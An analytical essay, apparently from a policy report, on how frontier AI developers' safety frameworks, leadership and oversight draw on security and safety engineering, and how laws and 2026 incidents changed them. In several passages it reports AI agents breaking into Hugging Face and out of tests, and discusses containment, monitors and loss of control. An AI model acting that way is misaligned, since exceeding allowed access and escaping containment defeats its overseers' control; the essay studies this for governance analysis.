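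Job advertisements show whom a company wanted to hire, but they don't cover everyone it employs, so a safety engineer may work on frontier models under another title. But neither developers' frameworks nor their senior appointments show that they have given safety engineers authority over frontier models, and such authority would probably be visible there.

### Who has authority

Dylan Scandinaro, who runs OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, comes from AI safety research. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that Scandinaro previously worked on AI safety at Anthropic. OpenAI's job advertisement said that test results should directly inform launch decisions and safety cases, so the holder of the post has a way to influence decisions.

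The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has more power. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for this kind of oversight because the board can reverse management's decisions. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli* reports that Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He helped develop a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and later led the US government's testing of AI models. He is well qualified to question OpenAI's claims about its models, but his expertise is in AI alignment rather than safety engineering.

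OpenAI also changed its reporting lines shortly before it learned of the Hugging Face breach. On 11 July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice president. This could bring safety staff into decisions about training earlier, as the York engineers recommend. But it also makes one executive responsible for both speeding up research and managing the people who may want to slow it down. Engineers deal with this conflict by putting safety specialists in the design team and having somebody outside the team check the result.

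It is standard practice for a chief executive to make the final decision. Ziosi and colleagues point out that international standards place ultimate responsibility for risk with top management, so that the people who set a company's priorities know about its risks. Under the standards, a separate body should also oversee those managers, and the work should have enough money and staff. Most of the frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues compared are unclear about resources or don't address them.

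David Robinson, who used to oversee OpenAI's safety reports, saw few signs of the older industries' influence. In Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he argues that AI companies lack the redundancy and slow, careful planning of nuclear plants and busy airports. He also urges the companies to recruit from such industries, which suggests that people from them did not already have much say.

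### What came from information security

Many of the developers' methods come from information security. Security teams used threat models, red teams, penetration tests and sandboxes before frontier models existed. Defence in depth is also a security term, so a developer that uses it may have borrowed it from its own security department rather than from nuclear safety engineering.

Stelling and colleagues give the same explanation for why the best score for containment, or protecting models from theft, was 74%, while the best score for safeguards against misuse was 40%. Similarly, OpenAI promised outside audits of its containment measures but made no equivalent promise for its other safeguards.

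However, the gap comes largely from Amazon, which earned the 74%. Amazon sells cloud computing to customers who expect detailed security, and it uses mathematical proofs to check some of its measures. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest-scoring developers, had no gap, as each scored 40% on both containment and misuse. Meta scored 10% for containment, and xAI and Naver scored 0%, although they could have used the same established methods as Amazon.

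A company therefore won't necessarily write a method into its framework just because the method is available. Self-interest may matter as much, because a stolen model costs its developer money, while most of the harm from misuse falls on other people. In 2024, Anthropic said that about 8% of its staff worked in security-related areas and that it expected this share to grow as its models became "more economically valuable to attackers".

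Borrowing from security also affects which dangers a company looks for. Anthropic's first policy covered containment, which in principle included the danger of a model copying itself off the company's computers. According to a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the October 2024 version covered only security, meaning protection against people stealing the model. The 2026 incidents were different, since agents broke out of tests without stealing any weights. But a company focused mainly on keeping thieves out may pay too little attention to what its own model can reach from inside.

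### Laws, politics and incidents

| Date | Outside pressure or event | Change that followed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | EU publishes its Code of Practice | xAI and Google DeepMind revise their frameworks within about ten weeks, and some promises become vaguer |
| September 2025 | California enacts Senate Bill 53 | Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework in December |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI stops some work, extends its monitoring and adds network barriers |
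| September 2026 | Six technology companies sign the White House accord | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors in November |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Too early to say |

California's law has the clearest effect on documents. Anthropic published its compliance framework less than two weeks before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Stelling and colleagues still scored the company's older, voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. The law therefore led Anthropic to write a new document, but not a more ambitious one.

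The same law may discourage ambitious promises, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework and a vague promise is safer than a precise one. But the law also requires a developer to justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their promises without a clear explanation before this rule existed, and Anthropic explained its February 2026 rewrite at length after the rule took effect. This is consistent with the law causing developers to explain their changes, but Anthropic was already explaining its changes in 2024.

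Companies that sign the Code must give the EU's AI Office a risk-management framework that meets set criteria. The vaguer frameworks that xAI and Google published in August and September 2025 are evidence that the Code had no quick effect on what companies publish, though both companies may have given the AI Office more detail in private. European officials gained the power to enforce the underlying legal duties on 2 August 2026, while OpenAI was still responding to the breach. The law may have added to the pressure on OpenAI that month, though the company attributed its slowdown to the breach and to its findings about Astra.

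New York's law could have influenced companies only as they prepared for it. Illinois's audit requirement addresses a larger gap, the lack of public compliance audits. That gap had not closed by autumn 2026, so the requirement can't explain any change visible by then.

The companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, 17 days after Amodei and Altman had promised embedded evaluators and a day after OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training. The accord could still have influenced both steps if the companies knew beforehand what it would contain. It better explains OpenAI's agreements in November, which OpenAI presented as part of its commitments under the accord. But Google, Meta and xAI also signed, and none of them had announced a similar arrangement by late November, so the accord was not enough on its own to produce such agreements.

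The incidents explain more of what OpenAI did, since both of its training pauses followed one. OpenAI's accident may also have prompted Anthropic's search of its old records, since Anthropic disclosed its own incidents within ten days of OpenAI's admission. But the breach probably doesn't explain everything that followed. METR and Redwood Research began testing OpenAI's monitors on 21 July, one day after OpenAI connected the attack to its agents, so they and OpenAI must have arranged at least part of that work earlier.

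The breach made OpenAI's new controls and its guidelines on safety cases urgent, but much of their content came from security and safety engineering.

The older industries also often changed after accidents. In 1988, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. British engineers already knew how to write safety cases, but regulations did not require offshore operators to produce them until 1992, after a public inquiry. So it doesn't count against safety engineering that AI developers acted after an accident, though it is a reason not to expect them to adopt the discipline just because it exists.

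### Unused practices and missing methods

The uneven results may also depend on whether there were established methods to borrow. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may be weak because developers haven't adopted mature practices that already exist, while risk analysis could be weak because the methods it needs may not exist yet.

If companies are simply not using good practices that already exist, at least one company should have each practice, and the others should be able to copy it quickly once somebody insists. Governance mostly fits this pattern. OpenAI and Naver scored 90% for board oversight of risk, while nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. NVIDIA promised regular drills to test its emergency plans. A board could create a risk committee at its next meeting without any new scientific discovery.

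If the method is missing, even companies that try hard should do badly, and outside pressure should produce more documents than measurements. Scores for measures against loss of control fit the first prediction, since the best company scored only 30%. But scores would also be low if no company had tried very hard, so the scores alone can't show whether the cause is a missing method or neglect.

OpenAI's response to the breach is more informative because the pressure was strong. Within weeks, it had new monitoring requirements and a rule for pausing after an alert, both of which used familiar methods. By late November, it still hadn't published how often a model may stray outside its authorised scope, or a complete safety case for a training run. The distinction predicts this pattern, but we would also expect it if OpenAI could make such estimates and preferred not to publish them.

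The two problems also don't correspond neatly to governance and risk analysis. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance that a model will escape human control. But asking outsiders how much risk they would accept needs no new method, and almost no framework provides for it.

The new audit and transparency laws could provide a better test. If companies respond by creating internal audit teams within a year but still can't defend a numerical risk estimate to an auditor with full access, a lack of methods will be the better explanation for weak risk analysis. If they produce good estimates as soon as the law requires them, they could probably have done so earlier.
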